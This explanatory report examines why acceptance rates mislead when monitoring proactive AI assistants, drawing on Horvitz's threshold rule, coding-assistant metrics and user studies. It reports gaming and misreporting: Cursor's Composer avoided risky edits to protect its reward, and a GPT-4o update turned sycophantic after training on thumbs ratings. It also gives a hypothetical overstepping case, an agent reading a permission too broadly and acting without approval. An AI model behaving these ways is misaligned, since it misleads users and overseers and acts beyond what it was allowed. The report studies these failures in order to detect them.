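# Monitoring proactive AI assistants: detecting drift that acceptance rates do not show

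## What is a proactive assistant, and what does its acceptance rate count?

A proactive assistant is an AI system that decides when to offer help or act, rather than waiting for a request each time as an ordinary chatbot does. It reads a stream of information, such as a person's email and calendar, and might propose a meeting time, point out that two appointments clash, or offer a reply the person has put off writing. Researchers were building such systems in the 1990s, and large AI companies brought them to a mass audience in 2026.

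The people who build these assistants often judge suggestions by their acceptance rate, which is the number accepted divided by the number shown. What that rate includes and leaves out depends on how an assistant comes to make a suggestion.

### One cycle of a scheduling agent

Suppose a scheduling agent arranges meetings for an office worker and has access to her mailbox and calendar. A colleague emails her asking to meet for half an hour next week to go over a budget. The agent infers that the message calls for a meeting and looks for free time. It has now reached a decision point, a moment when the assistant chooses whether to suggest something, and what to suggest. It can stay silent and leave her to handle the message, or it can suggest Tuesday at 10:00 and show her a draft reply.

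If the suggestion appears, she may accept it, edit it (for example, by changing the time to 10:30), reject it or ignore it. Ignoring is the hardest response to interpret, because she may have disliked the proposed time, missed the notification or already settled the matter in person.

The software records what she did, and a learning system uses the record to adjust its policy. A policy is the rule the assistant uses to pick what to suggest in a given situation. Engineers can write one by hand ("never propose a slot before 9:00") or train one on past responses. With a trained policy, each time she accepts a Tuesday morning slot, the assistant becomes somewhat more likely to suggest Tuesday morning when a similar message arrives. Some policies also choose partly at random. A suggestion's propensity is the probability with which the policy chose it. The cycle repeats when another message arrives.

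Commercial products already work this way. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) presented a feature that does research without being asked and delivers updates based on a user's chats, feedback and calendar. In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, Fidji Simo told users that their feedback shapes what Pulse does and that Pulse would learn their goals and style over time.

### When to speak and when to stay silent

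The classic paper on the choice at a decision point is Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). It describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research system that added automated scheduling to the Outlook email program. When a user opened a message, LookOut used a text classifier to estimate the probability that she would want to see her calendar or make an appointment. The developers had initially trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked the user whether she wanted help, or opened the calendar without asking and filled in its best guess.

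Horvitz derives the choice from four possible outcomes, depending on whether the user wants the help and whether the system acts. Each outcome has a utility, a number that expresses how good it is for the user. If p is the probability that the user wants the help, the expected utility of acting is p times the utility of wanted help, plus (1 − p) times the utility of unwanted help. The expected utility of doing nothing is calculated the same way, and the system should act when acting has the higher expected utility.

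The four utilities reduce to two quantities. Call *benefit* the amount by which a suggestion improves matters for a user who wants it, compared with silence. Call *cost* the amount by which a suggestion makes matters worse for a user who does not want it, again compared with silence. The assistant should then make the suggestion when

p × benefit > (1 − p) × cost.

Multiplying out the right-hand side and moving the terms in p to the left gives p × (benefit + cost) > cost, and so

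p > cost / (benefit + cost).

The fraction on the right is the threshold, p\*. Horvitz presents p\* as the point where two lines on a graph cross. He does not write out the fraction, but it follows directly from his equations.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wanted suggestion saves the office worker two minutes and an unwanted one wastes half a minute of her time. The threshold is 0.5 / 2.5, or 0.2, so the agent should sometimes speak up even when she probably doesn't want the suggestion. If she is concentrating on a difficult document and an interruption wastes three minutes, the threshold rises to 3 / 5, or 0.6. According to Horvitz, the threshold rises when the user is concentrating harder on another task and falls when the screen is larger, because an unneeded calendar window then covers less of the user's work. It also falls when the user is in a hurry, because she loses more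 when help doesn't arrive.

An assistant can also ask before acting, which replaces the single threshold with two. A needless question does less harm than a needless action, but a user who wants the job done gains less from a question than from the finished job. LookOut therefore stayed silent when the probability that the user wanted the job done was low, asked when it was middling, and acted when it was high. Users could set the utilities or the two thresholds.

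Mutlu's lecture slides on interaction design still present Horvitz's paper as the foundational framework for proactive systems. The rule's weakness in practice is that nobody observes p, benefit or cost directly. p is the probability that the user wants help, but a system can learn only from what she does. LookOut used as evidence whether she opened a calendar or scheduling function within a set time after reading a message. She could do that by hand, so LookOut could learn even from messages where it had offered no help, whereas an assistant that learns only from acceptances learns nothing from those cases.

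An unwanted suggestion can also do more than distract the user for a moment. In *Profoundly Proactive*, the investor and blogger M.G. Siegler (2026) argues that people will switch off an assistant that annoys them by speaking too often, and that suggestions that seem too well informed will also drive them away. He still considers speaking first the key to the new products, because many people don't know what to ask of a system that can do almost anything. Speaking first does help these users, but they also have little to compare that help with.

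### The assistants of 2026

Three large companies announced personal assistants of this kind within about six weeks. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) reported Meta's launch on 8 September. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented "dots" at the company's developer conference on 29 September, according to CityNews' *Altman unveils 'always-on' AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) date the research preview of Claude Duet to 21 October. Dots have since reached paying ChatGPT users worldwide, and Duet opened with a waitlist for US subscribers.

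All three read accounts that the user chooses to connect. According to OpenAI's product page, a dot can draw on email and calendars from Google, Microsoft or iCloud and on files in Google Drive. It can also use health and financial information that the user decides to share. Muse connects to Meta's own apps and to outside services such as Google Workspace and Apple Health, according to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop*. Duet is aimed at professionals and small-business owners, and The Indian Express reports that it can connect to more than 6,000 apps.

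They differ more in when they speak. Duet has the most regular schedule. It sends a briefing each morning, checks the connected accounts every few hours, and otherwise writes only when something needs the user's attention or approval. Inc. Russia reports that users can set what Duet messages them about and how often, and that constant checking would quickly use up their subscription limits. The price of computing therefore partly determines how often Duet reaches a decision point. Dots respond to changes in the connected accounts. OpenAI's examples include proposing a better time for a training run after the user's schedule shifts, and spotting a clash in the shifts at a volunteer event. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that works on a goal in the background, returns when something changes, and makes unprompted suggestions, such as a menu for a dinner party, from details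 a person may have mentioned only once.

Besides deciding when to speak, a proactive assistant follows rules about which actions need the user's approval. Muse asks before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase, but Engadget notes that it can complete "low-risk" tasks without sign-off. With dots, the user reviews every purchase, and OpenAI says its safety checks support instructions such as drafting an email but waiting for approval to send it. A dot has narrower permissions when it acts before anyone has asked for anything. Search Engine Journal, quoting OpenAI's help pages as of 30 September, reported that this "proactive research" can read permitted sources and save private notes but cannot directly message other people, change content through plugins or control a browser. According to NDTV Profit's *What Is Claude Duet?*, Duet shows the user what it intends to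 do and waits for approval before it sends a message, pays, signs a document or deletes a file, and it may not trade securities or move money between accounts even if the user agrees.

In Horvitz's terms, these rules apply to actions that would be so harmful if unwanted that the companies prefer to have the assistant always ask first, rather than rely on an estimated threshold. The rules don't cover how well an assistant judges what deserves attention. Anthropic acknowledges in the Indian Express report that Duet may misread a thread or misjudge what is urgent.

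The approval layer also makes acceptances harder to count. The office worker may approve a meeting invitation as a step in a task she gave her agent, or because the agent proposed the meeting unasked and she agreed. Only the second is an acceptance of a proactive suggestion, but a log may record both as "approved". Tasks that the agent completes without sign-off produce neither an acceptance nor a rejection. Changes to the product also affect the count. OpenAI says that dots have become less likely to ask for permission the user has already given, so approval counts from before and after that change are not comparable.

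### What goes into the fraction

Even for unprompted suggestions alone, the acceptance rate depends on how suggestions are counted, so a reported rate means little without its counting rule. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the scheduling agent reaches 200 decision points in a month and makes a suggestion at 80 of them. The user accepts 44 suggestions unchanged, edits and then accepts 12, rejects 9 and ignores 15. If only unchanged suggestions count as accepted, the rate is 44 out of 80, or 55 per cent. If edited ones count too, it is 56 out of 80, or 70 per cent. If the team also excludes ignored suggestions, assuming the user never saw them, the rate is 56 out of 65, or 86 per cent.

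Two further measures take into account the times the assistant stays silent. Coverage is the share of decision points at which the assistant makes a suggestion, here 80 out of 200, or 40 per cent. Yield is the number of accepted suggestions per decision point. With edits counted as acceptances, it is 56 out of 200, or 28 per cent, and it always equals coverage times acceptance rate (0.40 × 0.70 = 0.28). To calculate either measure, the developers must log when the assistant considered making a suggestion but did not. They must also decide what counts as one decision point. For an assistant that checks an inbox every few hours, it could be each check or each message examined, and the two choices give very different coverage.

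The acceptance rate requires none of this, which probably explains much of its appeal. The user's click is already in the log, so nobody has to run a survey or employ a reviewer. The user usually responds within minutes, whereas it may take weeks to learn whether Tuesday's meeting was worth holding, if anyone checks. Once a team has decided how to treat ignored suggestions, it has a value for every suggestion shown, so engineers can compare two versions of a policy within days and train the next version on the same data. Other measures of how much people use or respond to a product (engagement metrics), such as ratings, time spent or retention, tend to be sparser or slower. These are good reasons to record acceptances, but the rate does not measure how much the assistant helps, and it can rise while the help gets worse.

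### Three changes that look alike in a log

Suppose that in January the scheduling agent proposes slots across the working week and the user accepts 55 per cent of them. By June nearly all its proposals are for mornings, and she accepts 75 per cent. (These figures are also invented.) At least three different histories could have produced this log.

In one case, the agent has learned a settled preference. The user liked morning meetings all along and would have chosen them without the agent, in January as well as in June. The agent's afternoon proposals were mistakes, and it has stopped making them. Its developers intended it to adapt in this way, and it now saves her trouble.

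Another possibility is narrowing, where the assistant offers a smaller range of options or kinds of help even though the user's needs are as varied as before. In this case, the user accepted a few morning slots early on, so the policy proposed mornings more often and eventually stopped proposing afternoons. She accepts the mornings because they are tolerable and take one click, but an afternoon would have suited her better for some meetings. The agent may also have stopped suggesting that she decline a meeting or replace it with a short written update, because she accepted those suggestions less often.

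The third history is shaping, a change in the user's choices or preferences that the assistant causes. She used to keep her mornings for concentrated work and meet people after lunch. After months of accepting the assistant's proposals for morning meetings, she now books meetings in the morning even when it proposes nothing. Shaping can also be momentary, as when she accepts a proposed 10:00 meeting but would have picked 15:00 if she had opened the calendar herself.

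Drift is a gradual change in the assistant's behaviour, or in its effect on users, that nobody decided on. Narrowing is a form of drift, and so is shaping when it builds up without anyone planning it. The three histories can also overlap. For example, a user's mild preference for mornings may lead the assistant to offer little else, and the restricted offers may then strengthen that preference.

Telling them apart requires information that a record of suggestions and responses does not contain. This includes the options the agent could have offered but did not, and the user's unaided choices in both January and June, meaning what she chooses when no suggestion is shown. Developers can observe unaided choices by randomly withholding some of the suggestions the assistant would have made. If they have withheld none, they must rely on a weaker form of counterfactual evaluation, which estimates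 from other data what would have happened under a different policy or with no suggestion.

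## How can the acceptance rate rise while the help gets worse?

The simplest way is for the assistant to stop making the suggestions that users often turn down. Suppose a scheduling agent deals with two kinds of request. Routine ones, such as a half-hour call with one colleague, usually have an obvious answer. Hard ones, such as a meeting of six people in three time zones, rarely have a slot that suits everybody, and the user often rejects what the agent proposes. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

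In month 1 the agent reaches 1,000 decision points and makes a suggestion at 600 of them. The user accepts 80 per cent of the 200 routine suggestions and 35 per cent of the 400 hard ones. In month 6 the agent again reaches 1,000 decision points but makes only 250 suggestions, all routine.

| | Month 1 | Month 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine suggestions accepted | 160 of 200 | 200 of 250 |
| Hard suggestions accepted | 140 of 400 | none made |
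| Acceptance rate | 300 of 600 (50%) | 200 of 250 (80%) |
| Coverage | 60% | 25% |
| Yield | 30% | 20% |

The overall acceptance rate rose by 30 percentage points, but no kind of suggestion improved, since the user accepted 80 per cent of routine suggestions in both months. The overall rate is an average of the rates for the two kinds of suggestion, weighted by how many of each the agent makes. Routine suggestions grew from a third of the total in month 1 to all of it in month 6, and this shift accounts for the whole rise. Even if routine suggestions had got worse and the user had accepted only 70 per cent of them in month 6, the overall rate would still have risen from 50 to 70 per cent.

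The user accepts 140 fewer suggestions for meetings that are hard to arrange and 40 more for easy ones. She now arranges the hard meetings herself.

Trying to maximise the rate pushes an assistant this way. If the agent has made N suggestions and the user has accepted A of them, one more suggestion with probability p of acceptance brings the expected rate to (A + p) / (N + 1), which is lower than A / N whenever p is below the current rate. In month 6, a hard suggestion with a 60 per cent chance of acceptance would therefore lower the expected rate, however much time it might save. As the rate rises, a suggestion needs a higher chance of acceptance to avoid lowering it, so the agent ends up making suggestions only when acceptance is almost certain. Cognition's *Windsurf Tab v2*, a post about the Windsurf editor's code-completion feature, calls this end point a "Captain Obvious" model that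 appears once an hour.

### When silence is the better choice

The agent may still have been right to stop making hard suggestions. Under the threshold rule for when to speak, a suggestion is worth making only if its benefit, divided by the harm of an unwanted interruption, exceeds (1 − p) / p, where p is the chance of acceptance. For a hard suggestion with a 35 per cent chance, the benefit must be more than about 1.86 times the harm (0.65 / 0.35). For a routine suggestion with an 80 per cent chance, it need only be more than a quarter of the harm.

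Suppose an unwanted suggestion wastes two minutes. If a wanted hard suggestion saves three minutes, the 400 hard suggestions of month 1 saved 140 × 3 = 420 minutes and wasted 260 × 2 = 520, so the user is 100 minutes better off without them. If a wanted one saves ten minutes, they saved 1,400 minutes and wasted 520, so without them she loses almost 15 hours of help a month. Acceptance rate, coverage and yield are the same in both cases, so the developers also need an estimate of what a suggestion is worth.

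The hard suggestions may also have differed in their chance of acceptance, which the average of 35 per cent would not show. Perhaps 100 of them had a 65 per cent chance and the other 300 a 25 per cent chance, which again gives 140 acceptances. If an accepted suggestion saves three minutes and a rejected one wastes two, a suggestion is worth making only when its chance of acceptance is above 40 per cent. The agent should then have kept the 100 and dropped the 300, and a team that removed the whole category because of its average would have removed the 100 worth keeping.

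People do complain about assistants that make suggestions too often. GitHub reports that some developers found the Copilot coding assistant's feature for predicting their next edit too eager, and that it trained the feature to hold back more. Other developers asked for the opposite. In interviews with Cognition, some users called a model too aggressive and others said the same model wasn't bold enough, so Cognition let users choose how aggressive the model should be.

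*Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), first circulated in 2024 when GPT-4o was a leading model, tested the effect of frequency directly. In the experiment, 65 students did programming tasks in a web-based editor. Each worked for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one of three proactive versions. The proactive versions raised the percentage of test cases that the students' code passed by about 12 to 18 per cent. Part of that gain may have come from better information rather than from speaking first, since the ordinary assistant could not see the student's code.

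The most persistent version waited 5 seconds between suggestions instead of 20 and offered five at a time instead of three. Its prompts also contained less guidance. Only 47 per cent of the students who used it preferred it to the ordinary assistant, compared with 90 per cent for the calmer version and 80 per cent for a version that could also preview changes in the code. Students opened more suggestions from the persistent version than from the calmer one (9.5 per task against 6.4) but copied fewer (2.1 against 3.1). Neither difference was statistically significant, so they are only suggestive.

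The same experiment also suggests that a low acceptance rate does not prove that nobody wanted the help. The interface had an "accept" button, which added a suggestion to the chat so that the student could ask follow-up questions. Students pressed it 69 times and rejected suggestions 6 times. Counting only those clicks would give an acceptance rate of 92 per cent, but students mostly opened, copied or previewed suggestions. They most often accepted ideas for new functions and warnings about hidden bugs. Explanations of existing code and pointers to documentation were each accepted only once. A student who has read an explanation already has what she needs and has little reason to press a button. Chen and colleagues point out that suggestions with a lower acceptance rate can still help indirectly. Similarly, a scheduling agent's warning that two appointments clash has helped if the user reads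 it and phones a colleague, even if she never touches the notification.

### What the makers of coding assistants learned

GitHub Copilot proposes code while a programmer types, so it reaches a decision point every few keystrokes. GitHub explains in *The road to better completions* that it originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate. It later realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, and developers told it that the result did not match what they needed. Copilot's problem was therefore different from the scheduling agent's in month 6. An assistant can raise its acceptance rate by making few suggestions, but also by making many trivial ones that users have little reason to refuse. Coverage and yield would look healthy in the second case, because yield counts a completed word and a completed function as one acceptance each.

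GitHub then began to optimise for several measures together, including *accepted and retained characters*, the amount of suggested text that a programmer accepts and keeps in the final code. With a new model, this figure rose by 20 per cent and the acceptance rate by 12 per cent. The new goals also had a side effect. GitHub used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to produce whatever earns a numerical reward, and an early version wrote overlong completions full of comments. The company had to add a penalty for unnecessary commentary.

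A related measure is *characters per opportunity*, which Codeium, another maker of coding assistants, used to guide its own development. Nick, in *The Golden Metrics*, defines it as the product of five quantities:

attempt rate × feedback rate × acceptance rate × tokens per acceptance × characters per token.

The attempt rate is the share of opportunities at which the assistant tries to produce a suggestion, and the feedback rate is the share of those attempts that reach the programmer's screen. Their product is coverage. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. The product of the last two terms is the average length of an accepted suggestion in characters. The formula is therefore yield multiplied by average accepted length.

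Codeium's tests show why the earlier terms matter. A model with 60 per cent more parameters raised the acceptance rate by several percentage points. It was also slower, and programmers had often moved on before its suggestion appeared, so characters per opportunity fell until the engineers made the model faster. Nick also claims that competing products offered no suggestions in the middle of a line, which was about a third of all opportunities, because programmers accept fewer suggestions there. Codeium's own figures were 0.30 characters per opportunity in the middle of a line and 1.78 at the end. The claim about competitors comes from a rival's undated post, but it describes the same incentive as the two-month example.

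Length is still a poor measure of value. Cognition's *Percentage of Code Written* acknowledges that AI-written code is more likely to be easy boilerplate, and that a project may contain ten or a hundred times as much boilerplate as core logic. Programmers also create value by deleting code. Length hardly makes sense as a measure for a scheduling agent, since a suggestion to cancel a pointless weekly meeting may be shorter than one to reschedule a coffee.

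Two companies have published how much both the number of suggestions shown and the acceptance rate changed. The last column below shows the product of the two changes, assuming that the published percentages are relative changes and that the number of decision points stayed about the same.

| Update | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Implied yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot next edit, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | about +30% |
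| Copilot next edit, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | about 0% |
| Copilot next edit, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | about −4.5% |
| Cursor Tab, September 2025 | −21% | +28% | about +1% |

In April, Copilot made more suggestions and developers accepted a larger share of them, as one would expect from a better model. In May the acceptance rate rose by almost a quarter, but developers accepted about as many suggestions per opportunity as before. They saw fewer unwanted suggestions, an improvement they had asked for, and the rate at which they hid suggestions fell by 20 per cent. After the November update they accepted slightly fewer suggestions per opportunity. Whether that was a loss depends on which suggestions disappeared, and GitHub does not break the figures down by kind of suggestion.

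Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, got its result by training directly on acceptances and rejections. As Jain explains in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), the Tab feature handles over 400 million requests a day, and the company needs only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the responses for the next round of training. In a simplified example, the model earns 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for silence. The expected reward for speaking is

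0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model should make a suggestion when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent.

Under that reward, a scheduling agent would keep making its hard suggestions, which users accept 35 per cent of the time. With rewards of 0.5 and −0.5, the threshold would be 50 per cent and the agent would drop them. Whether training on acceptances drives an assistant away from hard work therefore depends largely on the two values the developers choose. The simplified reward is also the same for every acceptance, although Jain notes that the real one takes the size of the suggestion into account. The reward for silence is 0 whether the user needed nothing or badly needed help.

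*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the training of Composer, a later Cursor agent that edits code on request. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it could not lose reward for code it had not written. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, and the share of its responses that contained edits began to fall steeply. The team caught the change through monitoring and altered the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that this sort of cheating is harder to get away with among real users, who are trying to get work done, than in a simulation. In this case, though, the change showed up in how often Composer edited anything at all, a measure close to coverage.

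### The same suggestions, a higher rate

An assistant can also raise its acceptance rate by making the same suggestions at better moments. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026) tested timing with 32 people who answered factual survey questions. Their system used skin conductance and mouse movements to predict when a person was struggling, then offered an explanation from a language model. Each participant also received help at deliberately mistimed moments and at random ones. Participants accepted help most often when it was well timed. The share of correct answers rose from 41 to 62 per cent, and the share of cases in which the system missed a need for help fell from 50.9 to 22.9 per cent.

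Better timing improved the help itself in that experiment, and the researchers could show this because the questions had correct answers, which meeting times lack. Suppose a scheduling agent holds its suggestions until the end of the day, when the user has time to tap "accept". Her acceptance rate may well rise even though the proposed slots are no better than before, and somebody else may have taken the best ones by evening.

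*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) reports large differences between the moments when an AI assistant offered help. The researchers added a proactive feature, ProAIDE, to a commercial code editor and observed 15 professional developers doing their normal work over five days. ProAIDE intervened 229 times, offering a review after a developer committed code (saved a finished set of changes to the project's history), extra guidance when a request to the AI was ambiguous, and a follow-up when the developer had declined an AI edit.

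Developers opened 52 per cent of the 155 suggestions offered after commits, 46 per cent of the 35 after ambiguous requests and 31 per cent of the 39 after declined edits. These are not acceptance rates, because they count only whether the developer opened the suggestion. Developers actively dismissed 62 per cent of the suggestions made after declined edits, and one compared them to advertising. In the final survey, only 27 per cent of participants rated the assistant's suggestions as reliable.

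Kuo and colleagues conclude that assistants should offer help at natural breaks in the work. Their results fit that advice but do not isolate the effect of timing, because ProAIDE also offered something different at each moment. The figures also show the same effect as the two-month example, on a smaller scale. Developers engaged with about 48 per cent of offers across all three situations. If ProAIDE had made offers only after commits, the rate would have been 52 per cent without any suggestion being better, and developers who had turned down the AI's first attempt would have received no further offer, though they might still have needed help.

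Developers were using ProAIDE on 18 machines on the first day and 8 on the fifth, while the engagement rates stayed stable. The paper treats this stability as a sign of lasting value and notes that eight participants continued after the required five days. It does not establish why the others stopped. The stable rates are reassuring if those developers were busy with other work, but if they disliked the feature, the rates stayed level partly because they were no longer counted.

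The acceptance rate can rise simply because dissatisfied users leave. If 100 people each receive ten suggestions a month, and half of them accept seven while the other half accept three, the acceptance rate is 50 per cent. If 40 of the people who accept three then switch the assistant off, the remaining 60 accept 380 of 600 suggestions, or 63 per cent, though the help has not improved for any of them. Cognition expects users who keep deleting AI code to give up the tool, which would lower its own measure, the share of new code that the AI wrote. That holds only if the code these users then write by hand still counts in the calculation.

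Users can also accept more suggestions because they have stopped looking at them closely. Nick remarks that programmers get "a little dopamine boost" each time they press the key that accepts a suggestion, and feel that a tool is more useful when they can press it often. This is a vendor's observation rather than an experiment, but he concludes from it that a tool's developer may reasonably accept slightly fewer characters per opportunity in return for a much higher acceptance rate, because users will value the product more. By his own account of what the two measures mean, this trades slightly less help for more satisfaction. A habit of tapping "accept" does more harm with a scheduling agent than in a code editor, where one keystroke removes the text, because undoing a mistaken invitation means writing to everyone who received it.

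### When the assistant stops asking

The acceptance rate leaves out actions an assistant takes without asking. OpenAI changed dots so that they ask less often for permission users have already given. A change like this can raise or lower the rate, depending on which questions the assistant stops asking.

Suppose an agent asks for approval of 100 actions a month. Sixty are familiar, such as accepting an invitation to the weekly team meeting, and the user approves 57 of them. Forty are unfamiliar, such as moving a client call to make room for something else, and she approves 20. Her overall approval rate is 77 per cent.

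If the agent correctly treats her earlier approvals as standing permission for the familiar actions, it asks only about the other 40, and the acceptance rate drops to 50 per cent. The agent is probably more useful than before because it spares her 60 questions to which she nearly always said yes, though it also takes about three actions she would have refused.

Now suppose the agent reads an earlier permission too broadly. She once told it to move a client call, and it concludes that it may move any client call. It still asks about the 60 familiar actions but carries out the 40 unfamiliar ones on its own. The acceptance rate rises to 95 per cent, and each month the agent does 20 things that she would have refused. She may find some of them afterwards if she can review the agent's work. OpenAI, for example, lets users review what a dot is working on and its recent results. None of the 20 will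 count as a rejection, so the developers have to log every action the agent takes without asking and the permission it relied on.

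## Do ratings, retention and later corrections tell more?

Besides recording acceptances, developers can collect thumbs-up ratings, measure time spent and retention (the share of people who still use the product after a given period), run surveys, and check what happens to a suggestion after the user accepts it. Most of the published evidence on these signals comes from chatbots and social media, so applying it to a scheduling agent requires some care.

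### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI found that thumbs-up ratings can mislead when a company adds them up, even though a thumbs-up looks more informative than an acceptance because the user is judging the help rather than just taking it.

On 24 April OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

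OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's review. The update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably increased sycophancy further, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

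Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions, and an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users. The A/B test covered thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Results from both generally looked good. However, some of the expert testers who try out each new model by hand reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process. It launched the update despite the testers' concerns because the users who had tried it seemed to like it.

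OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, after two days of monitoring, it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The signals it monitored that weekend included user feedback, so feedback may have helped to expose the problem as well as to cause it. OpenAI does not say whether this feedback was ratings or written complaints.

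OpenAI then changed its launch rules so that problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, can now block a launch even if the A/B test looks good and the only evidence is a proxy measure or testers' judgment. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes. In its first statement, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

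In this episode, OpenAI used thumbs ratings both to help train the model and as one measure of the result. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-ups will tend to do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers have improved. The same would happen if developers trained a scheduling agent on ratings and then used ratings to check it for drift. Its users would also be rating proposed meetings before attending them.

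### High ratings for doubtful help

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which an AI assistant might weaken a person's judgment, then checked how users had rated such conversations. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, and the data came from its consumer chatbot, Claude.ai.

The main sample contained 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. The researchers used Clio, which uses language models to classify and summarise conversations so that researchers can study patterns without reading individual chats. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three risks: that the conversation might give the user false beliefs, replace her value judgments with the AI's, or lead her to act in ways that do not fit her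 values. The study calls these risks "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows what a person values or what she did next.

Severe cases were rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic's summary. When the researchers checked the classifier against human labels, more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of the human rating. That is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale, since it counts "moderate" as close to "severe". Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

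The ratings came from a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 on which users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three risks, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. When the transcript contained signs that the harm had occurred, the share fell below average if users seemed to have adopted value judgments or taken actions that were not their own, but stayed above average if they seemed to have adopted false beliefs.

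The lower ratings show only that ratings can reflect harm the user has noticed. Expressions of regret were among the signs the classifier was designed to detect, and a person who has just written that she regrets following the AI's advice is unlikely to click thumbs up. People who had come to believe something false mostly hadn't noticed, and they were still pleased with the conversation.

The study also has no ratings for more careful answers in the same conversations, and people who click a rating button may differ from those who don't. Sharma and colleagues argue that if users found these conversations unpleasant, the ratings should still have shown it. They also acknowledge that some people may want to defer to an AI.

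In the cases closest to a scheduling agent's work, Claude wrote complete messages for users to send. Many users asked for these messages and accepted them with little or no change, often in romantic or family matters. The researchers grouped together about 50 instances in which users had sent such messages. These users often regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". An office worker who approves a draft reply to a colleague usually has less at stake, but she too may approve a sentence she would not have written.

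A change in ratings over time is also hard to interpret. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose during the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Users may have brought more personal problems to Claude, or the newer models may have behaved differently. Better models may also have made fewer simple mistakes, which would have left users fewer of those to rate and made personal conversations a larger share of the sample. The same kind of shift raises an acceptance rate when an assistant stops making hard suggestions.

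The researchers also tested a preference model, a program that companies train to predict which answers people prefer and use as a reward signal. They generated 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to get an assistant to take over the user's judgment. Choosing the answers that the preference model scored highest barely changed the share of doubtful ones. In this test the model was less biased than raw thumbs ratings would suggest, but it did not correct the problem.

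### When people use more than they want

Time spent is an odd measure for a scheduling agent, because a good one should reduce the time its user spends on her calendar. More time might mean that she has found new uses for the agent or is cleaning up its mistakes. Even for products that people use for pleasure, longer use can coincide with less benefit.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes somebody will take it away. The host means well but has mistaken behaviour for preference. The paper likewise assumes a platform that wants only to make its users happy, so greed causes none of the problems.

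In the model, each user has an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is in front of it, and a considered self, which thinks ahead. Kleinberg and his co-authors treat the considered self's preferences as what the person actually wants. Suppose a user is looking through a stream of items, such as short videos. Each item is worth v on average to her considered self, and doing something else with the time would be worth W. After each item, there is a probability q that her considered self still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items give it nothing. But each item also has a probability m of tempting her impulsive self into viewing another, and when that happens she views it whether or not her considered self wants to.

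Her session therefore has two parts. The part she wants lasts 1 / (1 − q) items on average and brings a net benefit of v − W per item. The part she doesn't want lasts m / (1 − m) items on average and costs her W per item. This gives

expected items viewed = 1 / (1 − q) + m / (1 − m),

expected net benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − mW / (1 − m).

The temptation m adds to the first quantity and subtracts from the second. The results below use invented values of q = 0.8, v = 2 and W = 1.

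| Temptation (m) | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row she no longer visits, because her considered self decides whether to start a session and expects to lose by it. Just before that point, when m is 5/6, she views ten items and gains nothing. She would also view ten items, but gain 10, if the platform offered content that held her considered interest for longer (q = 0.9) and did not tempt her. The platform would record the same session length in both cases.

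Kleinberg and colleagues also analyze a case in which more tempting items are more valuable, so usage and benefit rise together at first. Beyond some point, usage keeps rising while benefit falls. Developers need outside information to know whether they have passed that point.

An assistant's closest equivalent to another chip is a suggestion that the user can accept with one tap. The comparison is loose, since few people find meeting invitations tempting, but laziness or haste would produce the same gap between what the user does and what she wants.

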